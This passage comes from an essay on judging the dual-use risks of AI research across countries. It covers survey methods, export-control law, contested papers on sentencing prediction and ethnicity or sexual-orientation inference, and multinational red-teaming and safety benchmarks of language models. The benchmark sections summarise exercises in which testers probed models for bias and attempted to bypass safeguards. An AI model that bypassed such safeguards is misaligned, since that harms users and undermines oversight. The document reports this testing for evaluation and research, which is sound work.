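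Fear is a greater worry with surveillance, because a Chinese respondent asked about police cameras by a stranger may well give the safest answer. The traffic study is slightly reassuring, since Chinese participants rated conventional surveillance no more favourably than Europeans and Americans did. If they had been praising anything connected with the state, that rating should have been higher too. But people may feel freer to criticise an ordinary speed camera than a new system the government is promoting.

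A list experiment protects respondents better. Half of them see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The police should not sort telephone calls by dialect." If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6 (invented figures), about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has revealed their opinion of it.

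Online panels also differ in who takes part. Kostka and colleagues weighted their samples to resemble people with internet access, which leaves out many poor and rural people. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which covered four countries, the average age was 42.0 in the American sample and 32.5 in the Chinese one, so an apparent difference between the two countries could partly reflect age. In van Liemt and colleagues' survey, 44% of the German respondents were 45 or older but every Nigerian respondent was under 35, so weighting could not make the Nigerian sample represent older Nigerians.

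The recruitment company can also affect the results. Lee and colleagues found that Singapore's labels tended to differ most from the rest, but they recruited the Singaporeans through a platform they used nowhere else. The difference could come from Singapore or from the kind of people who work for that platform.

### Measurement invariance

Researchers can check for some of these problems after collecting the answers. *Conditional Values* (2026), on attitudes to AI in 24 national samples, checks whether enough people answered each item. Of 192 items or parts of items, 170 had at least 20 valid answers in every country, and an analysis using only those 170 gave almost the same results. Data collection began in 2024 for 16 samples and in 2025 for the other eight, so, as the paper notes, the effects of timing cannot be separated from those of country. These precautions are useful, but having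 enough answers does not show that people in different countries understood a question the same way.

Measurement invariance is the condition that a question measures the same thing in every group. To test it, researchers ask several questions about one attitude and assume that each answer has this form:

answer = starting point + (sensitivity × attitude) + error.

Researchers want to measure an attitude, such as how strongly someone objects to voice surveillance. A question's sensitivity is how much the answer rises when the attitude becomes one unit stronger, and its starting point is the answer that someone with an attitude of zero would give. The test has three steps, and each matters only if the questions have passed the previous one.

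1. The team checks that the same questions go together in every country. People who object to the police recording calls should also tend to object to the police keeping voice samples. If the two answers are unrelated in one country, the questions are measuring something else there.
2. It checks that the sensitivities are equal. If they are, the team can compare relationships, for instance whether the attitude strengthens with age faster in one country than in another.
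3. It checks that the starting points are equal. Only then can it compare the countries' averages.

Suppose people in countries A and B object equally strongly to voice surveillance, with an attitude of 2. The team asks three questions, each with a sensitivity of 1 and a starting point of 1. People in country A answer 3, 3 and 3. In country B, the translator has rendered "keep voice samples" with a word that also suggests stealing, which raises the third question's starting point to 2. People there answer 3, 3 and 4, so country B averages 3.33 and country A averages 3.0, although their attitudes are identical. The team would find the faulty question in the third step and could drop it.

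The test fails if the whole scale shifts. If people in country B habitually answered one point higher on everything, their answers would be 4, 4 and 4. A stronger attitude would produce the same numbers, so comparing the three questions could not show which explanation was right.

### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short fixed story that all respondents rate on the same scale as the question of interest. Because the story is identical for everyone, a difference in its ratings suggests a difference in how people use the scale. In this invented example, two people rate three cases from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful):

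| | Person in country A | Person in country B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild story: a shop stores callers' voices for a week, with their consent | 1 | 2 |
| Question of interest: the police sort calls by dialect | 3 | 4 |
| Severe story: the police identify a man by his voice and jail him for joking about the mayor | 4 | 5 |

The raw answers to the question of interest are 3 and 4, so the person in country B seems to object more. The correction replaces each answer with its position relative to the stories. An answer below the mild story becomes 1, equal to it becomes 2, between the two stories becomes 3, equal to the severe story becomes 4, and above the severe story becomes 5. Both people rated the sorting of calls between the two stories, so both now score 3.

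Correcting for how each group rates the vignettes can reverse a result. When the political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004, Chinese respondents' raw answers suggested that they had more say in government than Mexican respondents did, but the corrected answers suggested that the Mexicans had more.

The correction assumes that each person uses the scale the same way for the stories as for the question of interest, and that people in every country see the same amount of harm in the stories. The second assumption is a problem for judgements of harm. If people in country B really do think it is worse for a shop to store voices, the correction will remove that difference as if it were only a difference in how they use the scale.

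Anchor stories work better when people already agree about them. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest using clickbait at one end of the scale and the exploitation of children at the other, but nearly everything a reviewer cares about would fall between those two, so everyone would score 3. Stories nearer the middle distinguish better between respondents, but people are less likely to agree about them. Describing the circumstances in detail reduces that risk. For example, if respondents are told that the police had no warrant and the man had no appeal, they don't have to guess these facts from experience with their own police.

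The traffic study's results on conventional surveillance serve as a rough anchor. Participants in China, Europe and the United States found conventional surveillance equally acceptable, so the gap over AI surveillance is unlikely to come from a general habit of choosing higher numbers in China. This makes the result more convincing than one from a single-question poll.

### From rating posts to judging research

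People rating a hateful post can see the harm, whereas people judging research have to imagine a later misuse, estimate how likely it is, and decide how much publication would contribute to it. Ratings of harmful content therefore mainly measure severity, not the likelihood of misuse or the number of people exposed.

These surveys are still useful when misuse would cause a harm that people have already rated. A reviewer of a paper on voice cloning can reasonably assume that people in the eight countries Jiang and colleagues surveyed would regard the resulting fraud as serious, but she would need local information about how often such fraud succeeds and whether victims get their money back.

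The 67% acceptance of facial recognition in China does not show that people there would see little danger in a public Tibetan dialect model. Kostka and colleagues asked about a different technology, and their respondents thought mostly of its benefits. A sample that matches China's online population also contains very few Tibetans, who make up about 0.5% of the country's population. Even a perfect survey of Chinese opinion would mainly measure what non-Tibetans think about a risk to Tibetans.

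Polls on military AI are a little more relevant to dual use. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, partly to learn whether they distinguish between military uses by how lethal and automated they are. But support for a government's own use of a weapon differs from concern that someone will turn a civilian tool into a weapon.

The polls also cover large parts of the world thinly. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, found 29 studies of how people perceive AI in general. Most covered the United States, Europe or Australia, and a sizeable group covered China, Japan, South Korea and India. Van Liemt and colleagues included Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico, but they asked what AI should depict. They also warn that their map of sensitivities could help someone target disinformation.

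## Laws and recorded cases: the same research used under different governments

Export laws, like polls of what people would accept, can be used to compare what countries regard as dangerous. They show what governments will stop, even at some cost to their own companies, but they mostly deal with harm that foreigners might do.

### What the control lists cover

In the European Union, exporters need a licence for a long list of items that have both civil and military uses. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that governments have recently extended such controls to quantum computers and 3D-printing equipment. The EU also has "catch-all" controls, which can cover an unlisted item because of how the buyer intends to use it. SIPRI explains that until 2021 there were three, covering weapons of mass destruction, military use in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally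 exported military equipment.

The United States also starts from military potential, but its Commerce Department has long required licences to export some police equipment, including equipment that identifies people by their voice prints, partly on human rights grounds. In October 2019 the department restricted American exports to 28 Chinese organisations because of their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. One was iFlytek, which supplied voice technology to the police in Anhui and Xinjiang.

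In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The catalogue has a broader purpose than China's separate list of dual-use items. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data" and AI agents that serve national defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure. Chinese analysts told the newspaper, which belongs to the Communist Party, that such updates prevent the outflow of core technologies.

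Officials also cited the risk of "misuse and abuse", as Chan reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces, which let customers use a model that stays on its owner's computers. A foreign police force might therefore be unable to install a restricted Chinese model but still able to use it over the internet.

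| | Main concern | Repression by a foreign government | Repression by the government that made the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Weapons and military use | Covered, for surveillance tools | Not covered |
| United States | Weapons and military use | Covered, for some police equipment and named buyers | Not covered |
| China's 2026 draft | National security and loss of core technology | Not a stated concern | Not covered |

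The last column reflects the fact that export laws apply only when something leaves the country. The draft might stop iFlytek from selling a foreign government a model trained on the Chinese police's voice database, because the recordings could count as sensitive data. It would not stop the Chinese police from using the same model on Tibetan callers. European export law likewise does not apply when the German asylum office uses dialect software in Germany.

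Governments can restrict their own conduct through other laws. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to infer a person's race, religion or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police work. A reviewer who checked only export lists would miss this ban. It covers sale and use within the Union, but a reviewer who read only the AI Act might wrongly assume that it also protects people in Kampala.

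Export controls also leave out most published research. The EU exempts basic scientific research, which it defines as work without a specific practical aim, though SIPRI finds that countries apply the exemption inconsistently. American rules generally exempt software that anyone may obtain and pass on, and AsiaOne reports that China's draft similarly exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Yet publication is the most likely way for a dialect model to reach a police force its makers had never heard of.

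Governments occasionally treat publication as an export. When the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier submitted his H5N1 bird flu experiments to an American journal, the Dutch government made him apply for an export licence, which it later granted. In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) compare this case with natural language processing and say that export controls do not govern algorithms. That claim was too strong even in 2020, because the European control list already covered some surveillance software, and China's draft controls would cover AI models directly.

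### The European exception for surveillance

The EU added a fourth catch-all control in 2021, after a decade of reports about European spyware. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) recounts several of the cases. In 2014 the organisation documented the Ethiopian government's use of two European products, FinFisher and Hacking Team's Remote Control System, against journalists and opposition members living abroad. The United Arab Emirates used both companies' software against the activist Ahmed Mansoor, who is now serving a 15-year sentence.

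The new control, Article 5 of the Dual-Use Regulation, covers unlisted surveillance items intended for use in internal repression or in serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. Internal repression includes torture and arbitrary detention, and the EU takes its definition from international human rights law. The article therefore gives legal force to something close to a minimum standard of rights, which local approval cannot override. Its application also depends on place, since exporters are supposed to consider the records of both the buyer and the destination country.

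Article 5 has a narrow reach. Under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), an item counts as cyber-surveillance only if it was designed mainly for covert surveillance. Exporters must make enquiries, but they have to notify the authorities only when they are "aware" of an intended misuse, which means they have positive knowledge of it and not just a theoretical risk.

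Voxlect, the public dialect classifier, would almost certainly fall outside this control, because its makers designed it to find where speech recognition works badly and know of no particular buyer. A company that built it into a system for secretly sorting telephone calls and sold that system to a police force could be subject to the control. Under the guidelines, a camera that films a street is likewise not a surveillance item in the legal sense, but a complete system that combines cameras with AI could be.

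An export officer asks whether a particular buyer intends a particular misuse, whereas a dual-use assessment has to consider future buyers. The European rule is a useful model for export decisions but a poor one for dual-use assessments, because almost every open release would pass.

The rule also does not reliably stop the exports it was meant to prevent. Human Rights Watch sent freedom-of-information requests to all 27 member states and found that they routinely licensed surveillance technology for governments with well-documented records of abuse. Its two main examples are exports from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. The regulation requires governments to consider a destination's human rights record but does not require them to refuse a licence because of it. Human Rights Watch obtained only a fraction of the missing data, partly because officials cited trade secrets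 and national security. The European Commission (2026) has since begun a full evaluation of the regulation.

### Predicting prison terms

The clearest case of reviewers in one country judging research from another began in 2019 at EMNLP, a leading NLP conference. In *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2019) collected 238,749 Chinese criminal cases and trained a program on 190,000 of them, keeping the rest to tune and test it. The program uses the charges and the prosecutor's description of what the defendant did to predict a sentence of 1 to 240 months for each charge. The team calculated the total sentence by averaging the longest term and the sum of all the terms. Two predicted terms of 12 months would give (12 + 24) ÷ 2 = 18 months.

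The team hoped to make criminal justice fairer and more efficient. The program was the best of those they tested, but its predictions were rough. It predicted the total sentence exactly in 8.6% of cases and came within 20% of it in 40.4%. For a man sentenced to 20 months, a prediction within 20% could be anywhere from 16 to 24 months. The program often lacked facts that a judge would have, such as a recent prior conviction. Its only input was the accusation, so it had no information about the defence.

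Leins and colleagues, at the University of Melbourne, used the paper to ask who should decide whether such work is acceptable. They objected that the team had removed defendants' first names but left surnames and places, which could identify people from ethnic minorities or thinly populated areas. They also pointed out that the paper mentioned no ethics review and no contact with defendants or court officials, and that the dataset would still contain a conviction if a court later annulled it.

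Their main objection was to the intended use. They did not see the paper as primarily a dual-use problem, because a program that influences criminal sentences may be harmful even when people use it as its makers intended. They thought one could argue that nobody should use algorithms for decisions about human freedom. Kaffee and colleagues later made the same distinction when they left tools for predicting reoffending out of their definition of dual use.

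Leins and colleagues seem to have misunderstood where the Chinese data came from. They took the judgments to be those of the Supreme People's Court, from which there is no appeal, and asked how that court's judges would weigh the program's output. The judgments came from a website that the Supreme People's Court runs for courts at every level. The example in the paper they criticized is a man who caused trouble in a bar and bit a policeman, which is not a matter for a country's highest court. Defendants convicted in a lower court in China can normally appeal once. Correcting the mistake still leaves the paper open to criticism, and it strengthens the complaint about annulled convictions, since more of the judgments could have changed. A reviewer who knew Chinese courts would have caught the error quickly.

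The Chinese team had also recognized part of the danger before the Australian critique was published. The ethics section of their paper warns that the program could learn past discrimination by race, class or age, and that judges might come to depend on it. It stresses that mistakes could keep people in prison for years or release dangerous criminals. For these reasons, the team recommended using the program only as an anonymous checker when other judges review a decision. The Australian critique was most useful on the privacy of the defendants, which the Chinese team did not discuss.

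China's highest court has since taken a position between the two. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tells courts to support AI that predicts the outcome of litigation and warns when a judgment deviates from the usual standard. It also bars AI from deciding any case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), the court's president repeated in March 2026 that AI must stay "assistive" and that only judges can bear responsibility.

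The Melbourne critics and the Chinese court agree that a machine should not pass sentence, but only the court thinks it should advise judges. Some Western courts also allow such advice. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court ruled that judges could consider a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence.

A French law of 2019 makes it an offence to reuse data about judges or clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. This is narrower than the description by Leins and colleagues, who say the law makes it illegal to analyse any judge's decision by algorithm. A French researcher may therefore study sentences but may not profile the judge who passed them, whereas Chinese policy encourages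 tools that flag unusual judgments. The French rule mainly protects judges from scrutiny, while the Chinese one helps their superiors scrutinise them, and neither was written chiefly for defendants.

Leins and colleagues doubted that the Association for Computational Linguistics should act as an ethical gatekeeper or had the resources to do so. The conference's call for papers had given reviewers no way to reject work on ethical grounds. They suggested that papers with new datasets should describe where the data came from and whom it could harm, and that releasing code or models might require a structured risk assessment. They also thought that involving the relevant legal authorities would have helped. Here those authorities are the courts, which are the program's intended users, so defence lawyers would be a better check on it.

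### Inferring ethnicity, sexual orientation and religion

A second Chinese case is a paper that a Wiley journal published in 2018 and later retracted. Researchers in China and at Curtin University in Australia had photographed students at a university in Dalian to study which facial features distinguish Uyghurs, Tibetans and Koreans. Their stated interest was scientific, but China was then detaining Uyghurs on a huge scale. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that police in Sanmenxia had used facial recognition about 500,000 times in one month to check whether people were Uyghur.

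Four researchers asked Wiley to withdraw the paper in 2019. The publisher at first declined, saying that the article concerned a technology and not its application. Curtin later asked for a retraction too, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 because of problems with consent and ethics approval, not because of what the police might do with it. The same research on properly obtained photographs would have avoided those problems and been just as useful in Sanmenxia. An ethics board following its usual rules could have approved that version without discussing the police.

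Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University used photographs of white Americans from a dating site to train a program that guesses whether a person is gay. Shown one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, it picked out the gay man 81% of the time. Wang and Kosinski presented the work as a warning, arguing that governments and companies could already do this and that people needed to know. American gay rights groups called the work dangerous and bad science. Other researchers showed that the program might be responding to glasses, make-up and camera angles more than to the shape of a face.

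Poor accuracy offers little protection in a country that punishes homosexuality. Wang and Kosinski imagined 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with five photographs of each. Of the 100 men their program rated most likely to be gay, 47 were. A police force that believed the program would find 47 gay men and wrongly suspect 53 others. In California, most of these 100 men could go to court if an employer acted on the result. In Uganda, where sex between men carries a life sentence, the threat would come from the state. The likelihood and severity of misuse therefore depend on where the program is used.

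There is no public record of a government using this program, so the harm is only feared. In the case of religion in India, the harm is on record, but it happened before the research. Rochana and Sugat Chaturvedi trained models to infer religion from South Asian names because data on religion there are scarce. They applied the models to past elections and found that Muslim representation among candidates had declined. Regulators in the United States have similarly used surnames and addresses to estimate borrowers' race and detect discrimination in lending. An American reviewer could easily regard the Indian models as a tool for fairness, as their makers do.

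During the 2002 violence in Gujarat, attackers carried computer printouts of the addresses of Muslim families and businesses. More than a thousand people died, most of them Muslims. The attackers didn't need machine learning, and many Indians can guess a person's religion from a name. A model that does the same would mainly add speed, by turning any long list of names into a list of Muslims. Whether that matters depends on which lists are already public, which a local reviewer would be likely to know.

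### From vision papers to surveillance patents

Patents give some idea of how much research ends up in surveillance, which single cases cannot show. In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (2025), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues examined more than 19,000 papers published at a leading computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The number of papers contributing to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. The United States and China produced by far the most of these papers.

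The team also closely read a random subset of 100 papers and patents, and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans, such as their faces, everyday activities, or homes and offices. This was often hard to see because many papers referred to people as "objects". That alone could lead a reviewer in any country to miss a surveillance use if she relied on a paper's abstract.

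These figures count research that extracts data about humans, which is a broader category than surveillance. For example, a system that stops a car from hitting pedestrians also has to detect humans. The conference also grew greatly over these decades, so part of the fivefold rise reflects a larger field. An earlier study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower category, counting work on algorithms such as facial recognition that someone could use to watch individuals or groups. That category still includes software that tags friends in photographs.

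A patent also does not show that police used the technology. Its owner may never build the product, or may sell it only to shops. The study does show that academic vision research commonly leads to surveillance technology, and that this starts in America as often, or nearly as often, as in China. This should make Western researchers uncomfortable if they think of surveillance as something that other countries do with their work. But the patents do not show which governments bought the results or what they did with them, so they cannot show how the harm differed between countries.

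### How far the cases go

The public record tends to document either dual-use research or a harmful use of technology, but not a link between them. There is good evidence of who used FinFisher and against whom, but its makers sold it for surveillance from the start. In the case of the Dalian photographs, a paper exists and police used the same kind of tool, but there is no evidence that they relied on that paper. A company could have developed its own method or taken one from many other papers. This makes it hard to say what withholding a particular paper would have achieved.

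The cases show that some misuses are possible, and often how they would come about. Sanmenxia, for example, shows that ethnic sorting by face is a realistic concern. The cases are much less useful for estimating how likely misuse is. They become known because a journalist, a campaigner or a colleague complained, and this happens more readily when the paper is in English and the government concerned is unpopular in the West. Comparing four well-known cases with the 19,000 papers from one conference does not give a rate of misuse. The true number of cases could be far higher, since police forces rarely say which papers they have read.

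Hindsight also makes it hard to judge whether local reviewers would have done better. Nobody asked a Uyghur scholar about the Dalian paper beforehand and recorded the answer, so we can only guess now that one would have objected. The prison-term paper is a rare exception because Chen and colleagues published their concerns before critics responded. They foresaw that judges might rely too heavily on the program, and three years later their country's highest court made a rule against letting AI decide cases. However, they overlooked the defendants whose surnames they had left in the data.

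## Trials of assessments that include people from more countries

Several recent projects have asked people in more countries to look for harms in advance, though most tested finished AI models instead of research proposals. These tests can show whether a wider group notices more harms, but not whether it would also be better at judging how a paper could be misused.

### Harms that local testers added

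In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence invited 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology to test four language models for cultural bias. The experts came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam, and tested the models in English and in a language of their own country. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. Testers in red-teaming exercises like this one usually attack a model deliberately, but the organisers told these participants to behave like ordinary users.

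IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how the experts chose what to look for. IMDA started from a nine-category bias test written for the United States and gave the experts a version that added geography and left out physical appearance. Each country's team then voted for its three greatest concerns. Five of the nine teams chose geography, as many as chose gender or socio-economic status. The Indian team's top concern was caste, which was on neither list. South Korea's team asked for physical appearance, which was in the American test but not in IMDA's version. Vietnam's team chose age, but was worried about prejudice against the young.

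Caste and geography were therefore gaps in the American list. The other choices mostly reordered its existing categories or changed the direction of the prejudice.

Local knowledge mattered more for recognising a harm than for categorising it. When a tester asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, a model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. The tester flagged these choices as racial stereotypes, but a reader in California might have noticed only that the characters were diverse.

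In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) found similar cases with programs that generate images. They worked with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India, avoiding capitals and the largest cities. Some participants in Nigeria flagged a picture of a cat's eye as harmful because people there associate cats with witchcraft. Existing lists of harmful images had no category for harms of this kind, such as ominous symbols and violations of religious norms.

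Some local harms are closer to dual use. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains tests for ten countries, with 25 kinds of harm that are the same everywhere and 25 specific to each country. One of South Korea's is fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a very large deposit instead of monthly rent. Translating an English list of frauds would not have produced this category. A reviewer who knew about *jeonse* would also understand that one successful fraud could cost a tenant most of their savings, which affects the severity term in the formula for expected harm.

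National teams can still miss harms within their own countries. Neither disability nor sexual orientation made any team's top three in Singapore, although the Indonesian experts described prejudice against gay people in their society. *DisaBench* (2026) instead started from the affected group, with no existing list of harms. More than 100 people with disabilities, from several parts of the world, took part in five workshops. The project kept a category only if the harm appeared in model outputs and mattered to the community. One harm it found was that a model's answers became worse after a user mentioned a disability.

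### Translated tests and locally written ones

Government institutes have instead given the same test in many languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on work by bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two models from 2024 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The organisers fixed five categories in advance: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from existing tests, and people who knew each language judged whether the replies were safe and relevant.

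On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, and within about 10 to 15% of the English figure. Privacy was an exception, with the English score about 8 points below that of the best other language for one model and 14 points below it for the other.

Because the categories were fixed, the exercise could find a known harm in a new language but could not add a category such as caste. Even known harms did not always apply in another country. One prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poetry became invalid when the Canadian team judged it, because his copyright in Canada had expired in 2016. That team was assessing Cantonese replies with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind, so it had to consider Canadian law as well as the Cantonese language.

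The institutes drew different lessons from such problems. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, while the Korean contributors wanted prompts general enough that results would not depend on national context. Both requests are reasonable, but they conflict, because rewriting a prompt for Korea makes it more relevant there but makes the Korean score harder to compare with the French one. Choi and colleagues used a sensible compromise, in which half the harms were shared and half were local.

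*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating language from local knowledge. It tested safety filters, programs that decide whether a request or reply is harmful, on material from seven Southeast Asian countries. Every item had an English version. Some items covered general harms and were translated from existing tests, and others came from lists of things people should not do in each country.

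Switching from English to a Southeast Asian language lowered the filters' scores by about six points out of 100, while switching from general harms to local prohibitions lowered them by about 36, even when everything was in English. The filters handled requests that mentioned a local festival or politician well if the intention was obvious, but failed when the correct answer depended on a local norm. A reviewer who reads a paper in perfect English translation could have the same difficulty.

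The 36-point drop for requests probably exaggerates the problem. With the score that Tasawong and colleagues used, random guessing would get roughly the percentage of items that are harmful. The local set contained more borderline requests, which the team counted as safe, so guessing would score lower on it. For replies, the team counted borderline cases as harmful, which should have the opposite effect. The drop was still 21 points, so the local items do seem to be harder.

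A model can also pass a safety test because it doesn't understand the prompts. Choi and colleagues tested 27 models made for particular countries and found that several with few unsafe replies often gave irrelevant or incoherent ones. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports the same for Yoruba, where poor comprehension limited what six models did more than any safety policy did. These models could give more unsafe replies as their Yoruba improves.

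### More cultures or more people

Adding people nearly always adds harms, even if the newcomers have the same background as everyone else. Suppose one tester in 500, in any country, would notice a particular harm. The chance that a group of *n* testers includes at least one who notices it is

1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ.

A group of 104 testers would have a 19% chance of finding the harm, and a group of 524 would have a 65% chance. That is more than three times as high, even though culture plays no part in the example.

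Rastogi and colleagues compared harmful images submitted by two groups through a similar interface. In Ghana, Nigeria and India, 524 participants submitted 26,139 images. In an earlier online challenge open to people anywhere, 104 participants submitted 3,025. The submissions from the three countries had much more varied cultural references and mixed local languages with English. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that distinct communities add variety that more prompts alone would not.

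This is probably true of the examples that depend on local beliefs. It is harder to say how much of the overall difference came from culture, because the local participants also attended workshops, received daily feedback from supervisors, and were encouraged to draw on their own surroundings. Comparing equal numbers of prompts from the two groups would control for size but not for this coaching. Outsiders given the same training and hours would make a fairer comparison.

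The other trials compared languages or countries, or had no comparison at all:

| | Who took part | Who chose the harms | What the trial compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | 54 experts from nine countries, and 308 people online | The experts, starting from an adapted American list | English and regional languages; no group of outsiders |
| Vij and colleagues | Annotators for ten languages | The organisers | The same prompts in different languages |
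| Choi and colleagues | 20 annotators from ten countries | The team, an AI model and the annotators | Countries, with different prompts in each |
| Tasawong and colleagues | Annotators from seven countries | The annotators and existing tests | English and local languages; general and local harms |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 524 people in four places | The participants, after training | A smaller online group |

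The Singapore trial cannot show whether nine more American experts, given the same time, would have found as many new examples of bias. They would probably not have put caste first, but they might well have raised geography. The harms that *DisaBench* found may also partly reflect the extra hours of searching, since both professional testers and people with disabilities took part.

Comparisons within a trial can mislead as well. In Singapore, annotators agreed that 49.2% of the English replies testers had flagged as biased were biased, compared with 67.2% of those in regional languages. IMDA treats this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, while noting that the testers' language skills also influenced the result. But staff connected with IMDA graded the English replies, and an annotator from each country graded those in regional languages. If the national annotators were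 stricter about bias, the gap would appear even if the models were equally safe in all the languages.

Comparisons between countries have similar limits. Choi and colleagues tested ten leading models and found that 34.5% of attacks written for the United States produced an unsafe reply, compared with 57.0% of those written for the United Arab Emirates. However, the prompts, language and annotators also differed between the countries. Rates varied far more between models than between countries, with averages ranging from 2.8% for the safest model to 98.8% for the least safe.

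### Who decides what is harmful

Several projects that describe themselves as local left much of the judgement to a machine. Choi and colleagues had an AI model search the web for harms specific to each country. Two native speakers then ranked about seven candidates in each category, and the team kept the top five. At this step, the annotators could remove a bad suggestion but could not add a harm that the model had missed. Ten of the 20 annotators also co-wrote the paper.

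*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) began with questions written by 155 doctors, teachers, religious leaders and other experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda. GPT-5, an American company's model, then wrote five to eight rules for answering each question, so the experts chose the questions but not the standard for a good answer. Other models wrote conversations that kept or broke the rules, and Google Translate put them into African languages. Four volunteers checked 20 items each.

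The best-performing model scored 98 out of 100 at spotting broken rules in English and 81 when both the rules and the conversations were in African languages. This is good evidence that English results overstate how well such filters work in Africa, but weaker evidence of how Africans judge harm. The team also had to drop Tumbuka, a language spoken in Malawi, because the machine translations were too poor. A method that relies on machine translation will tend to leave out the languages that existing technology serves worst.

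Letting people write the rules themselves would not remove the difficulty, because they disagree. Tasawong and colleagues had four annotators label each item in the set of local prohibitions, and the annotators disagreed more about these items than about general harms. Some Thai annotators considered criticism of the royal family safe and others did not. The team introduced a third label, "sensitive", for items without a clear majority. This is more honest than forcing a verdict, and a dual-use panel could do the same. IMDA's annotators disliked having to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and some suggested a sliding scale.

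The Thai example raises a more serious concern about whose norms count. Tasawong and colleagues asked annotators to judge whether a text was appropriate under their country's traditions and regulations. In a country that jails its critics, that instruction could make political criticism count as unsafe. Choi and colleagues also included laws on blasphemy, insulting monarchs and online speech, but they tested whether a model noticed the risk. Warning a user that a joke about the king could lead to prison protects the user. Refusing to discuss the king mainly protects the king, so a test that treats the two responses alike would fall below the minimum standard of rights.

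### Reviews by universities and international bodies

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein and colleagues set up, is closer to dual-use assessment because it takes place before research funding is released. Applicants had to describe the risks of their project and commit to ways of reducing them, and the panel could ask for revisions. In a survey after the first 41 proposals, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

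These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group reporting on its own behaviour. There was no comparison group of similar proposals that skipped the review, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The panel also brought in more disciplines but not more countries. The design could still work with members from other countries, and the panel controls funding, which most of the model-testing exercises do not.

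UNESCO's ethical impact assessment is meant for use in any country. It follows from the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in 2021. In the assessment, those who build or buy an AI system are asked to identify who could be harmed and to involve them. It is easily confused with UNESCO's readiness assessment, which dozens of countries have used to examine their own laws, skills and institutions. A reviewer can use a country's readiness report to check whether a data protection authority exists, but the report does not evaluate particular AI systems. The number of countries that have completed a readiness assessment therefore does not show how well the impact assessment works.

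The World Health Organization took a looser approach in its 2022 framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. It set out shared values and principles for governments, funders and laboratories to adapt, arguing that no single system of oversight would suit every country. This flexibility is a better fit for the laboratories that Bezuidenhout visited, which lacked the offices and budgets that standard duties require. But it also allows countries to do very little, and two years later Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines still relied on guidelines and voluntary committees. Every member state received the framework at the same time, so there is no group of countries without it for comparison.

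*Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) presents a fixed alternative from the Netherlands, a list of 15 yes-or-no questions for people who work with microorganisms. They cover matters such as whether a project could make an agent spread more easily. The questions come from 22 sources, almost all European, North American or from international bodies. This may do little harm for biological facts, because a virus spreads by the same mechanisms in Kampala and Rotterdam, but the last question, about consequences for society, depends much more on the place. A researcher who answers "yes" or "unknown" is supposed to consult a biorisk adviser, which assumes that the institution employs one.

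### Pay, strain and power

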